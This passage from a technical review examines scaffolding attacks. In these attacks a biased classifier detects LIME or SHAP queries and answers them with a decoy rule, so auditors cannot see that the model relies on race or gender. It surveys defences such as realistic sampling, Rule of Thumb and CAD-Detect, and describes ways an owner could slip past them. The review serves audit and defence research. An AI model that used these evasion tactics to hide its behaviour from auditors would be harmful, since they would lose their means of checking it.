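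SHAP was harder to mislead. In Slack and colleagues' example explanation, race lost most, but not all, of its attribution. With two decoys, race still ranked first for a third of COMPAS defendants. The German Credit percentages come from only 100 applicants, so the difference between 84% and 85% in the table is not meaningful.

### Why two decoys hide less from SHAP

With two decoys, the harmless rule returned their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Slack and colleagues attribute the weaker result to local accuracy, the requirement that SHAP's attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output. When no single feature explains this difference, SHAP tends to divide the attribution among several features.

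Extending the two-feature example shows how large the effect is. Suppose the sensitive feature and the decoys are independent in the background data, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that both the biased rule and the harmless rule return 1 for the person being explained. Suppose also that the detector recognises every query. If the harmless rule uses a single decoy, SHAP gives that decoy an attribution of one half. If the rule is the XOR of two decoys, knowing only one leaves the average output at one half, and both are needed to determine it. SHAP therefore splits the credit equally, giving each decoy one quarter.

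If the detector recognises a share $q$ of queries, the sensitive feature receives an attribution of $(1-q)/2$. A single decoy receives $q/2$, so it overtakes the sensitive feature when $q$ exceeds 50%. With two decoys, each receives $q/4$, and $q$ has to exceed 67% before they overtake it.

The requirement is stricter when the two rules disagree about the person. Suppose the biased rule returns 1 and the harmless rule would return 0. The real input gets the answer 1, but most of the queries get answers from the harmless rule, which cannot account for that 1. Local accuracy still requires the attributions to add up. The output for the complete input enters the Shapley formula once for each feature, always with the factor $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of features. SHAP thus divides the unexplained part, which averages $q$ here, equally among all features. This raises the attribution of the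 sensitive feature and offsets part of the decoys' negative attributions:

$$\phi_{\text{sensitive}}=\frac{1-q}{2}+\frac{q}{M},\qquad \phi_{\text{decoy}}=-\frac{q}{2}+\frac{q}{M}\ \text{(one decoy)}\quad\text{or}\quad -\frac{q}{4}+\frac{q}{M}\ \text{(each of two)}.$$

With ten features, the share of queries that the detector must recognise before a decoy outranks the sensitive feature is:

| | One decoy | Two decoys |
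|---|---|---|
| Both rules give this person the same answer | 50% | 67% |
| The rules give different answers | 62.5% | 91% |

If the harmless rule is unrelated to the sensitive feature and returns 0 and 1 equally often, the two rules give different outputs for about half of all people. With a detector that recognises 80% of queries, the attack would then demote the sensitive feature for everyone if it used one decoy, but for only about half of them if it used two. These percentages are not predictions for COMPAS, because real detectors do not miss queries at random, but they show why a second decoy can weaken the attack even when the detector is equally good.

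### What it costs to mistake a real person for a query

When the detector flags a real person's record, that person gets a decision from the harmless rule. Fidelity, the share of real inputs on which the manipulated model gives the same answer as the original biased one, measures how much this matters to the owner. If the detector flags a share $a$ of real inputs, and the two rules agree on a share $c$ of those, then

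$$\text{fidelity}=1-a(1-c).$$

An unrelated decoy that is 0 or 1 with equal probability agrees with any yes-or-no rule half the time, so $c$ is one half. On that assumption, the SHAP attack's 91% fidelity on COMPAS means the detector flagged about 18% of real defendants. The 75% fidelity on Communities and Crime means it flagged about half of the real communities.

The success rates may therefore overstate how often SHAP was misled. SHAP identified something other than race for every community, but the model may really have used the decoy for about half of them, which would make those explanations correct. On COMPAS, SHAP was wrong for at least 66% of defendants, even if it was right about all of the 18%. The LIME results don't have this ambiguity because the manipulated models produced the same outputs as the biased ones on every test record.

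The owner can trade fidelity against concealment. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) describes a detector that scores how realistic an input looks and applies the biased rule to everything that scores at least 0.5. Lowering this threshold would apply the biased rule to more real people, but also to more of the explainer's queries. Someone who wants to discriminate in most cases may accept a fidelity of 80%, but a lender whose profits depend on the original model's decisions may not, particularly if the harmless rule is a poor predictor.

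False alarms may not always be so common. Rawal and colleagues rebuilt the attack on all three datasets and predicted the models' answers from the sensitive feature alone, using the answers for real records with similar values. Their predictions matched 95.5% to 100% of the answers, including 98.5% for Communities and Crime with one decoy and a model designed to fool SHAP. A match that high would be surprising if the detector had flagged half the communities. This measure differs from fidelity, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the attack does not always lower fidelity to 75%. Rawal and colleagues scored explanations they had written by hand and did not measure how LIME and SHAP ranked the features of the rebuilt models.

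### Changing the explainer or its settings

An auditor can sometimes defeat the attack by using an explainer that the owner did not prepare for. On COMPAS, models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, because a detector trained on LIME's noisy records has not learned to recognise the records KernelSHAP makes. Models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

Running both explainers could therefore expose a model built to fool only LIME, because SHAP would still identify the sensitive feature. However, the two also disagree about models that nobody has manipulated, so a disagreement is a reason to investigate but not evidence of deception. Rawal and colleagues give the example of a neural network that predicted diabetes for one patient. In SHAP's explanation, the patient's body mass index counted against the prediction, while in LIME's it counted in favour.

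Changing an explainer's settings was much less effective. Slack and colleagues varied LIME's kernel width from $0.15\sqrt{M}$ to $0.95\sqrt{M}$, around a default of $0.75\sqrt{M}$, and the attack worked equally well throughout. Changing the distance measure made no difference either. Both settings change only how much weight LIME gives each answer, which doesn't help if nearly all the answers come from the harmless rule.

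For SHAP, they trained the detector on background data made of ten cluster centres, and the attack worked just as well when the explainer used five or fifteen. It became stronger when they replaced the background data with zeros, possibly because a record with several zeros is easier to recognise. An owner therefore needs to know roughly how the auditor's explainer generates its queries, but not its exact settings. These tests covered only COMPAS, and only changes to the explainer that left its queries unrealistic.

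### Replications and more realistic models

The one-feature rules are a severe test because the attack has to hide a model's complete dependence on race or gender, but they also make the bias easy to find without an explainer. Slack and colleagues report a demographic parity ratio of 0 for the biased classifiers, which means that one group never receives the outcome that the other does. A table of the model's decisions by race would show this immediately. A more realistic biased model might combine race with criminal history or income, and its owner could then attribute a difference between groups to those legitimate features. A false explanation would be more useful there, but these experiments do not show how well the attack works on such a model.

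The invented decoys are another weakness. An auditor who learned that a bail decision depended mainly on a meaningless column would probably ask why it was in the data. The attack still succeeded in most cases with a more convincing decoy, the loan rate in German Credit.

Later experiments with one-feature rules mostly agree with the original ones. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) again deceived LIME about every COMPAS test record, whether they used one decoy or two. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) provides a more independent check, using a different kind of detector based on gradient-boosted decision trees. With two decoys on COMPAS, race never appeared in LIME's top three features. SHAP still ranked race first for 41.6% of defendants, compared with 33% in the original experiment.

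LIME failed completely in these COMPAS tests even though the detectors were right only about 84% to 86% of the time on new data. On German Credit, gender never ranked first with either explainer, but LIME ranked it second for every applicant. An auditor who read past the top feature would have seen it, although a rank alone does not show whether its coefficient was large enough to matter.

Researchers developing defences also use the attack as a standard test. One such defence, *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), looks for answers that differ from those the model gives to similar inputs. Baniecki and Biecek list five papers that use the attack this way, most of them on at least one of the original three datasets. These repeated tests show that the attack is easy to reproduce on small tables, but they add less evidence about larger or more complicated models.

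Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, tested this attack on models trained on many features. Their four datasets covered phishing, network intrusions, malware and fraudulent online shops, and ranged from 1,140 to more than 235,000 records. On each, they trained a logistic regression, a set of boosted decision trees and two neural networks. They chose one feature per dataset to hide, such as whether a shop's web domain was new. The biased branch was a model trained with this feature, and the harmless branch was one trained without it.

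This design avoids the suspicious decoy because the auditor sees an explanation of an ordinary model that doesn't use the hidden feature. Mistaking a real input for an explainer's query should also do less harm, since the input still gets a sensible prediction. Mia and Pritom report that the manipulated models performed about as well as the originals. However, equal accuracy is a weaker requirement than fidelity, because two models can be right equally often and still disagree about individual cases.

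They also trained a single detector on both LIME's and SHAP's queries. One model can therefore be prepared for both explainers, which weakens the case for using them to check each other. Their detailed example is a neural network that identifies fraudulent shops. Before the attack, LIME always ranked the hidden feature third, but afterwards the feature was no longer in the top five. SHAP ranked it first in more than 60% of cases before the attack and in lower positions afterwards.

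Mia and Pritom say the results for the other datasets and models were similar, but the paper shows only this one case. That case is evidence that the attack can hide one feature of a model that uses several. However, the hidden features were technical, and none of the datasets concerned decisions about people. A credit or bail model may use other features that closely track race, and removing race from the harmless branch would leave those in the explanation.

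## Do more realistic perturbations stop models from hiding what they use?

More realistic perturbations make it harder for a model to hide the features it uses, but how much harder depends on how closely they match the data and whether the adversary has prepared for them. A scaffolding attack works because a detector can distinguish an explainer's queries from real inputs. Several defences therefore change how LIME or SHAP generates its queries, and a recent method, Rule of Thumb, makes no queries. These defences often expose the sensitive feature when the adversary is unprepared. Fewer tests have let the adversary adapt, and their results are mixed. Realistic queries also change what an explanation means, because the explanation can then assign importance to a feature the model never uses.

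### How realism limits the detector

Realistic queries force the model's owner to choose between deceiving the auditor and applying the biased rule. Let $q$ again be the share of queries that the detector recognises, and $a$ the share of real inputs that it flags by mistake. For any detector that judges one input at a time,

$$q\le a+\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the real inputs and the queries. This distance is 0 if both follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

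In the two-feature example, a single decoy outranked the sensitive feature once $q$ passed 50%. LIME's noise can push $\delta$ close to 1, which lets the owner pass 50% while flagging almost no real people. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the detector has to flag more than 40% of real people, who then get their decisions from the harmless rule. If $\delta$ is 0, it has to flag more than half of them, so the owner can hide the bias only by no longer applying the biased rule to most people. Fidelity then falls below 75% if the decoy agrees with the biased rule half the time.

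El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, consider two models that give the same answers on every input that satisfies a set of rules. They prove that an explainer that queries only such inputs, with the same random draws, returns the same explanation for both models. A model's owner therefore cannot change the explanation by altering the model's answers on inputs that break the rules. The paper also shows that if the explainer makes even one query that breaks the rules, that can be enough to change the explanation.

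Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate over whether to repair explainers or train more robust models. An auditor who suspects the model's owner can only repair the explainer. Even with realistic perturbations, LIME may send thousands of variants of one person's record within seconds, and a company's query service could detect this pattern. The detectors in the experiments below check each input separately, so the results do not cover this possibility.

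### Replacing noise with generated records

The most informative test comes from *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, by Domen Vreš and Marko Robnik-Šikonja. They replaced the sampling in LIME and SHAP with data generators, which learn the patterns in real records and produce new records, an approach often called focused sampling.

Their example is a dataset of house sizes and prices. When SHAP explains a prediction for a large house and treats its price as missing, it fills in the prices of other houses, including small ones. A detector can easily recognise a large house with a very low price as artificial. A generator that has learned how price depends on size would mostly produce large, expensive houses.

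Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three generators:

- TreeEnsemble builds a forest of random trees from real data. To make a record, it follows a path down a tree, sets the features it meets on the way, and draws the others from the values found at the end of the path.
- The generator rbfDataGen fits a set of normal distributions to the data and samples from them.
- MCD-VAE uses a neural network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. Random parts of the network are off each time, so the reconstructions differ slightly.

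They also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by averaging over random orderings of the features. It fills in missing values from individual training records instead of cluster centres.

The tests used the same three datasets and the same kind of one-feature rules as the original attack, and the adversary could train its detector on the improved queries. The table shows how often the sensitive feature ranked first when the attack used one decoy.

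| Explainer's sampling | Detector's training queries | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, ordinary noise | Ordinary noise | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME, TreeEnsemble | Ordinary noise | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LIME, TreeEnsemble | TreeEnsemble | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| SHAP, ordinary background | Ordinary background | 43% | 10% | 18% |
| SHAP, TreeEnsemble | Ordinary background | 93% | 28% | 24% |
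| SHAP, TreeEnsemble | TreeEnsemble | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| IME, ordinary sampling | Ordinary sampling | 77% | 67% | 8% |

With TreeEnsemble, LIME withstood even a prepared adversary on COMPAS and German Credit, but it failed completely on Communities and Crime, which has 100 features. Many of these are shares of the same population, such as the percentages of different ethnic groups, and have to add up to a fixed total. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think the generators failed to capture these links while the detector learned them.

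SHAP's improvement largely disappeared once the adversary prepared for it. On COMPAS, TreeEnsemble raised the share of defendants for whom race ranked first from 43% to 93%, but a detector trained on TreeEnsemble's records cut it to 20%. With two decoys, the share rose from 33% to 99%, then fell to 50% with the retrained detector. This is probably because SHAP still mixes the values of two records, and the mixture may be unrealistic even when both records are realistic. LIME uses each generated record whole.

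Realistic perturbations may work against unprepared adversaries partly because the detector was not trained on them, and not only because they are realistic. Ordinary LIME, with its unrealistic noise, ranked race first for 99.7% of COMPAS defendants when the detector had been trained on MCD-VAE's records instead of LIME's. An attack that has not been adapted to a defence is therefore a weak test of it.

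However, the prepared attack applied the owner's biased rule to fewer real defendants. In one set of COMPAS tests, a model with a detector trained on ordinary perturbations applied the rule to 98% of them. When the detector was trained on TreeEnsemble's records, this fell to 54%. The owner could raise it to 85% by lowering the probability needed to accept an input as real from 50% to 30%, but this hid the rule somewhat less well. At a threshold of 70%, the model applied the rule to only 14% of defendants.

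Because of these false alarms, some explanations that ranked the decoy first may have been correct, as in the original experiments. SHAP's 20% on COMPAS therefore does not show that it did worse with TreeEnsemble than with no defence.

Switching to a generator also changed LIME's explanations of ordinary classifiers considerably, but it barely changed SHAP's. IME resisted the attack fairly well on two datasets without a generator, but it needed about 45,000 samples for a random forest on COMPAS. TreeEnsemble reduced this to about 27,000, with a slightly larger error. All the generators need representative data, which the auditor may have to get from the company under investigation. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

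### Giving more weight to similar people

An auditor can also keep SHAP's usual background data and give more weight to replacement values that are close to the original ones. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, call this Neighbourhood SHAP. It replaces SHAP's plain average over background records with a weighted one:

$$v_\sigma(S)=\frac{\sum_b w_b\,f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})}{\sum_b w_b},\qquad w_b=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_{\bar S},\,b_{\bar S})^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

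Here $D$ is the distance between the person's own values and the replacements, and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. A very large bandwidth gives ordinary KernelSHAP. A small bandwidth puts nearly all the weight on replacements that resemble the original values, so the mixtures are more likely to be plausible.

Only the weights given to the model's answers change, so the model can receive exactly the same queries as before. A detector may still recognise the implausible queries, but the answers to them get very little weight. Changing the weights did not protect LIME in the original experiments, probably because LIME's noise makes even nearby samples recognisable. Neighbourhood SHAP's nearby samples, by contrast, are mixtures that can consist entirely of values from real records.

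Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained two kinds of detector to tell real records from the explainer's queries, and both did significantly worse when the replacements came from nearby records. They then repeated the scaffolding attack on COMPAS with a bandwidth of 0.5. The decoy had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race received a larger share of the total attribution than with KernelSHAP. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test covered only ten defendants and one decoy unrelated to race.

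Small bandwidths also shrink the attributions towards zero, because a comparison with nearly identical people leaves little to explain. For the toy model that returns $r$, with independent features that are 0 or 1 equally often, ordinary SHAP gives $r$ an attribution of one half for a person with $r=1$. If $r=0$ and $r=1$ are a distance of 1 apart, a bandwidth of 0.5 reduces the weight of a replacement with $r=0$ to $e^{-4}$, and the attribution falls to about 0.018. An auditor can rescale the results, but the results vary more between samples when few similar records exist. Distances also become less meaningful as the number of features grows.

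Attributions can also change sign for a model that was not built to deceive. When Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a prediction of bicycle rentals on a hot day, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it a negative one. Both were consistent with the data, because rentals generally rise with temperature but fall slightly among very hot days. The two methods compare the same day with different groups of days, and an auditor has to decide which comparison matters.

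### Constraints, orthogonal steps and knockoffs

Experts can also write rules that exclude impossible records. CLIME, a version of LIME that Shrotri and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses such rules to control its sampling. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* describes CLIME as effective at mitigating the scaffolding attack, but notes that it needs hand-written rules and works only on discrete data.

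El-Mahmoud and colleagues apply a similar idea to models that detect network intrusions, where many rules are clear. A record cannot contain flags from one network protocol if the traffic used another, and a maximum cannot be lower than the corresponding average. Their versions of LIME and KernelSHAP repair queries that break these rules.

The new explanations were less repeatable. In six settings, ordinary LIME listed the same top features in every run, while the average overlap between runs of the new version was 0.575 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new version also samples differently, so the repairs may not be what reduced repeatability. These experiments included attacks that alter network traffic to evade the classifier, which is a different problem from a model that hides a feature. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave the study of attacks that adapt to the rules to future work.

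A detector could also work on records that meet the constraints, because a record can satisfy every rule and still be very unlikely. The theorem guarantees only that an explanation is unaffected by differences between models on records that break the rules. That guarantee would not apply if a model's owner built a detector to separate common valid records from rare valid ones.

EMaP, by Vu, Mai and Thai (2022), perturbs inputs at right angles to the data manifold, the surface on or near which the real data lie. If the data formed a ring, this would mean moving points directly inwards or outwards. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* reports that these perturbations preserve the shape of the data better and help against the scaffolding attack, but gives no figures for comparing EMaP or CLIME with focused sampling. Moving points at right angles to the surface also takes them off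 it, so a sufficiently precise detector might still recognise the queries.

Knockoff imputation has a stronger mathematical basis. A knockoff is a synthetic partner for a real record. Its defining property is that swapping any group of features between the two leaves their joint distribution unchanged. When SHAP fills in missing features with knockoff values, it performs exactly this kind of swap. For a random real record $X$, its knockoff $\tilde X$ and any group $S$ of known features,

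$$(X_S,\tilde X_{\bar S})\ \text{has the same distribution as}\ X .$$

The queries for a random selection of people therefore follow the same distribution as real data, so $\delta$ is 0. This guarantee requires perfect knockoffs, but in practice the auditor has to estimate them from a sample, and a detector can exploit any errors, as it can with the other generators.

Closely linked features cause another problem. If two features are always equal, the only valid knockoff is an exact copy of the original record. The explainer would then query the model with the same input repeatedly, which cannot show which of the two features the model uses.

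### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

SHLIME, from 2025, leaves the queries unchanged and combines the two explainers by multiplying each feature's LIME coefficient by its SHAP attribution. Chauhan and colleagues hoped to keep LIME's resistance to weak detectors and SHAP's more gradual decline against strong ones. On COMPAS, the accuracy of the combined explanation stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then fell gradually.

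The two-feature example shows when multiplication helps. Suppose the detector recognises a share $q_L$ of LIME's queries and $q_S$ of SHAP's, and both rules give the person the same answer. The sensitive feature's product is proportional to $(1-q_L)(1-q_S)$ and the decoy's to $q_Lq_S$, so the sensitive feature ranks first whenever

$$q_L+q_S<1 .$$

A detector that recognises 70% of LIME's queries but only 20% of SHAP's would fool LIME but not the combination of the two. If it recognises 80% of both, each explainer gives the decoy four times the attribution of the sensitive feature, so their product gives it sixteen times as much. This threat is realistic because Mia and Pritom have already trained one detector on the queries of both methods. Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP, and acknowledge that this does not allow a fair comparison.

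Multiplication also loses direction, since two negative attributions have a positive product. Chauhan and colleagues have not yet shown how well SHLIME explains ordinary models on a wide range of data.

### Using only answers to real inputs

Rule of Thumb removes the detector's target. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, fit a single additive formula to the answers that a model has already given on real inputs:

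$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(G+\sum_{j\in J}f_j(x_j)\Bigr).$$

Here $C(x)$ is the model's answer and $G$ is the best guess with no information about the input. The term $f_j(x_j)$ is how much the guess should change when the value of feature $j$ becomes known, and it serves as that feature's attribution. For a classifier, $F$ converts the sum into a probability. The formula has to work for any group $J$ of known features, so training repeatedly hides a random selection of features.

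Rawal and colleagues tested Rule of Thumb in ten experiments with scaffolding attacks on criminal justice and credit data. LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of cases in all but one comparison, where the decoy still came first more often. Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in 100% in six.

This success follows largely from the design, because the method uses only answers to real inputs and the biased rule determines most of them. The size of its advantage is less certain, because SHAP recovered race more often in the original COMPAS experiment.

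One-feature rules also suit an additive formula. Suppose a model instead returned the exclusive or of race and another independent feature, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Neither feature alone would help predict the output, and no sum of separate effects could express the rule. Rule of Thumb would give both features an attribution of zero. SHAP would divide the credit between them, as it did between two decoys.

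The attack in these experiments targeted explainers that generate queries and was not adapted to Rule of Thumb. An owner who knew that the auditor would submit a public dataset could program the model to recognise those records and apply the harmless rule to them. The auditor can avoid this by using decisions the company has already made about real people, because the owner could not have falsified them without treating those people differently.

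Rule of Thumb also works on text, where LIME and SHAP can be very slow. Rawal and colleagues used it to explain a language model's predictions of court rulings. The first explanation took 1,160 seconds on ordinary hardware and each later one took less than 0.1 milliseconds, while SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. Both methods matched law students' judgments of which passages mattered about equally well, but the experiment did not include a model that hid what it used.

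### True to the model or true to the data?

Rule of Thumb measures how well a feature predicts the model's answers, not whether the model uses that feature. Rawal and colleagues even apply it to features that the model does not receive as inputs. Versions of SHAP that choose realistic replacement values by conditioning on the known features have the same problem. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that such methods can give a nonzero attribution to an unrelated feature.

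Suppose a model returns $r$ and ignores $u$. Each feature is 0 or 1 equally often, and they are equal in 90% of real records. For the input $(1,1)$, ordinary SHAP gives one half to $r$ and nothing to $u$. Conditional SHAP takes into account that someone with $u=1$ probably also has $r=1$. Learning $u$ therefore raises the expected answer from 0.5 to 0.9, and the attributions become

$$\phi_r=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.9)\bigr]=0.3,\qquad \phi_u=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.9-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.2 .$$

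The feature the model never reads receives 40% of the credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum reject this kind of result in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They treat feature relevance as a causal question about how the output changes when someone sets an input to a different value. Changing $u$ has no effect on this model's output, so the attribution to $u$ should be zero, even if testing this requires unrealistic inputs.

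Frye and colleagues take the opposite side in *Shapley-based explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They want explanations to depend only on the model's behaviour where real data occur, because its behaviour elsewhere may be arbitrary. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. An explanation should be true to the model if someone wants to know how that model works, and true to the data if they are using the model to learn about the world.

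An auditor may have reason to want both kinds of explanation. Suppose a model reads only a person's postcode, which is closely linked to race. An explanation that is true to the data would attribute part of the prediction to race, which could alert the auditor to unequal treatment. But it would be misleading to present this as evidence that the model used race as an input, and the company could rightly reply that it never did.

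Ghalebikesabi and colleagues offer Neighbourhood SHAP as a way to stay near the real data while keeping the properties of ordinary SHAP, but it does not always do both. In the example with 90% agreement and a bandwidth of 0.5, their formula gives about 0.010 to $r$ and −0.008 to $u$. Treating $u$ as missing changes the weights of the background records, which shifts the average value of $r$ because the two features are linked. The COMPAS test could not reveal this because its decoy was unrelated to race.

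The owner of a biased model could also exploit the way conditional SHAP shares credit. If four other features were exact copies of $r$, conditional SHAP would divide the attribution of 0.5 equally among all five, giving each only 0.1, even if the model used only the original. An unrelated feature with a modest real effect could then rank above race, and the owner would not need a detector or false answers.

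No sampling method can completely resolve the dispute. Suppose $r$ and $u$ are always equal in real data. Then a model that returns $r$ and one that returns $u$ give identical answers to every real input. By the reasoning in El-Mahmoud and colleagues' theorem, an explainer that queries only real inputs must give both models the same explanation, so it cannot tell whether a model uses race or a perfect proxy for it. An unrealistic query such as $(1,0)$ could distinguish them, but a scaffolding attack can detect that query and return a false answer.

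## Can an auditor detect a model that answers an explainer differently?

An auditor can sometimes detect such a model by comparing its answers to an explainer's queries with its answers for similar real people. In a scaffolding attack, the model uses the harmless rule to answer most of the queries, so some of these answers conflict with the biased rule's decisions about very similar real records. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, by Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer, uses these conflicts to detect the attack and repair the explanation. Their test could identify every attack they tried, but with LIME it worked only within a very narrow range of thresholds. The test also becomes weaker as the two rules agree more often.

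The auditor in this scenario can query the model but sees only its final decision, such as "high risk", not a probability. The auditor doesn't know what kind of model it is, but has a separate sample of real records that the company probably did not train on. The company doesn't know when the audit will happen or which explainer the auditor will use.

### Scoring an answer against similar real records

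The method starts with a scoring rule called KNN-CAD (k-nearest neighbours conditional anomaly detector). The auditor first submits the reference records to the model and stores its answers. To score the answer to a new input, the auditor finds the $k$ reference records closest to it and separates those that received the same answer from those that received a different one. The score is

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}},$$

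where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the farthest neighbour with the same answer and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the farthest with a different answer. A low score marks the answer as abnormal. If one of the groups is empty, its distance counts as infinite, so the score is 1 when every neighbour received the same answer and 0 when none did. Carmichael and Scheirer used 15 neighbours and measured distance by adding up the differences between standardised features.

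The following example uses ten neighbours and a model that answers 0 or 1:

| Answers for the ten nearest real records | Score if the model answers 1 | Score if the model answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eight are 1 (farthest at distance 1.2), two are 0 (farthest at 1.5) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Eight are 1 (farthest at distance 1.5), two are 0 (farthest at 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

KNN-CAD works as intended in the first row, where the biased rule gives 1 to all similar people, the harmless rule gives 0, and the score is 0. When the neighbours' answers are mixed, the score is much less informative because it compares distances, not the number of neighbours on each side. In the last row, an answer that contradicts eight of ten neighbours gets the higher score because the two that agree with it are very close.

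### Comparing scores on real and perturbed inputs

A single low score is weak evidence, since an ordinary model can also treat two similar people differently. CAD-Detect therefore compares many scores. The auditor uses 90% of the reference records as possible neighbours and sets aside the rest. The explainer makes perturbed copies of those remaining records, and KNN-CAD scores the model's answers to both the originals and the copies.

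CAD-Detect then plots the cumulative distribution of each set of scores and subtracts the area under the curve for real records from the area under the curve for perturbed ones. For scores between 0 and 1, the area over the whole range equals 1 minus the average score, so the difference is

$$\Delta=\bar s_{\text{real}}-\bar s_{\text{perturbed}} .$$

A large $\Delta$ means the model's answers to perturbed inputs fit their surroundings much worse than its answers to real inputs. The auditor reports an attack if $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold.

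Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime, using the same one-feature rules as the original attack. For comparison, they also ran models with no scaffolding, which follow the same rule for real inputs and the explainer's queries. The table gives the average $\Delta$ over ten trials.

| | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
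| LIME, honest model | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| LIME, attack with one decoy | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| LIME, attack with two decoys | 0.30 | not tested | 0.12 |
| SHAP, honest model | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| SHAP, attack with one decoy | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| SHAP, attack with two decoys | 0.25 | not tested | 0.12 |

With SHAP, any threshold between about 0 and 0.12 separates the attacked models from the honest ones. With LIME, the threshold must lie between 0.11 and 0.12, a range no wider than the standard deviation between trials. If the results are normally distributed and the auditor sets the threshold at 0.115, the test would wrongly flag the honest COMPAS model in roughly three trials out of ten and miss each attack on Communities and Crime about as often.

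An auditor would also have to choose the threshold in advance, but Carmichael and Scheirer found the range of thresholds that worked after measuring models they already knew to be honest or manipulated. Their honest models also used very simple rules, so the results provide little evidence of how often CAD-Detect would wrongly flag an ordinary neural network, whose answers may vary in more complicated ways.

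LIME is harder to defend because even the nearest real records are not very similar to its unrealistic queries, so the auditor has difficulty judging what a normal answer would be. The number of features probably matters too. Communities and Crime has 100, so race has little influence on which records count as neighbours. Many groups of neighbours will then contain both answers, so a false answer will not stand out.

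The test needs little data. KNN-CAD performed almost as well with 10% of the COMPAS records as with all of them, and CAD-Detect's results became consistent after about 1,000 perturbed queries. LIME used 5,000 for a single explanation in these experiments, so an auditor can check for the attack before generating a full set of explanations. The auditor should still send the queries slowly to avoid raising suspicion. Carmichael and Scheirer also suggest mixing queries about different people, so that the company does not see many variants of one record in a row.

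### When the two rules rarely disagree

CAD-Detect works only if the biased and harmless rules disagree often enough near real data. Let $q$ again be the share of queries that the company's detector recognises, and let $c$ now be the share of those on which the two rules give the same answer. The attack changes the model's answer on only $q(1-c)$ of the queries, and each change lowers a score by at most 1. If the attack leaves the answers for real records unchanged, then

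$$\Delta_{\text{attacked}}-\Delta_{\text{honest}}\le q(1-c).$$

A harmless rule based on an invented feature unrelated to race agrees with the biased rule about half the time, so CAD-Detect can find many conflicts. If the harmless rule instead uses a neighbourhood or occupation that closely tracks race, and the two rules agree on 95% of queries, the attack can raise $\Delta$ by at most 0.05. With LIME, $\Delta$ already differed by 0.04 between models without the attack, so an auditor could easily mistake such a rise for an ordinary difference between datasets.

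The harmless branch in Mia and Pritom's attacks was an ordinary model trained without the hidden feature, so those attacks are closer to this case than the ones in these experiments. If two models each classify 95% of real inputs correctly, they must agree on at least 90% of them. They may disagree more often on unrealistic queries, but a company that expects this test could choose a harmless model that agrees with the other model at least as often on those queries.

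The company could also give false answers to only some of the queries. In the two-feature example, a single decoy ranks first once the harmless rule answers more than half of them. If the rule answered a random 55% of LIME's queries about Communities and Crime, $\Delta$ would rise only from 0.09 to about 0.107, below every threshold that worked. The same strategy on COMPAS would give about 0.21, which CAD-Detect would still detect. Carmichael and Scheirer did not consider a company that uses the attack irregularly, but they acknowledge that infrequent manipulation can be hard to detect.

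Other kinds of manipulation may avoid these conflicts. In *Crushing the Evidence*, a preprint from August 2026, Kumar and Kasyap report that manipulation during training can conceal a feature and evade CAD-Detect.

### Removing suspicious queries before fitting the explanation

CAD-Defend uses the same scores to repair an explanation. LIME or SHAP generates its queries as usual and records the model's answers. CAD-Defend discards every query whose answer scores below a threshold, draws replacements, and repeats this until it has enough queries. The explainer then fits its surrogate to the queries that remain.

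The experiments used a strict threshold of 0.75. For a query to reach it, the farthest neighbour with a different answer must be at least three times as far away as the farthest neighbour with the same answer. This is impossible if all the neighbours lie at distances between 1 and 2, so a single neighbour with a different answer is then enough to remove the query. CAD-Defend therefore mostly keeps queries from regions where the model gives all similar people the same answer.

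Carmichael and Scheirer measured the repair with a rank correlation that is higher when an explanation ranks the features used by the biased rule above the others. Even a correct explanation can score well below 1, because the order of the unused features also affects the correlation. The honest models' scores are therefore a better benchmark than 1.

| | Honest model, ordinary explainer | Honest model, CAD-Defend | Attack with one decoy, ordinary explainer | Attack with one decoy, CAD-Defend |
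|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| LIME, German Credit | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
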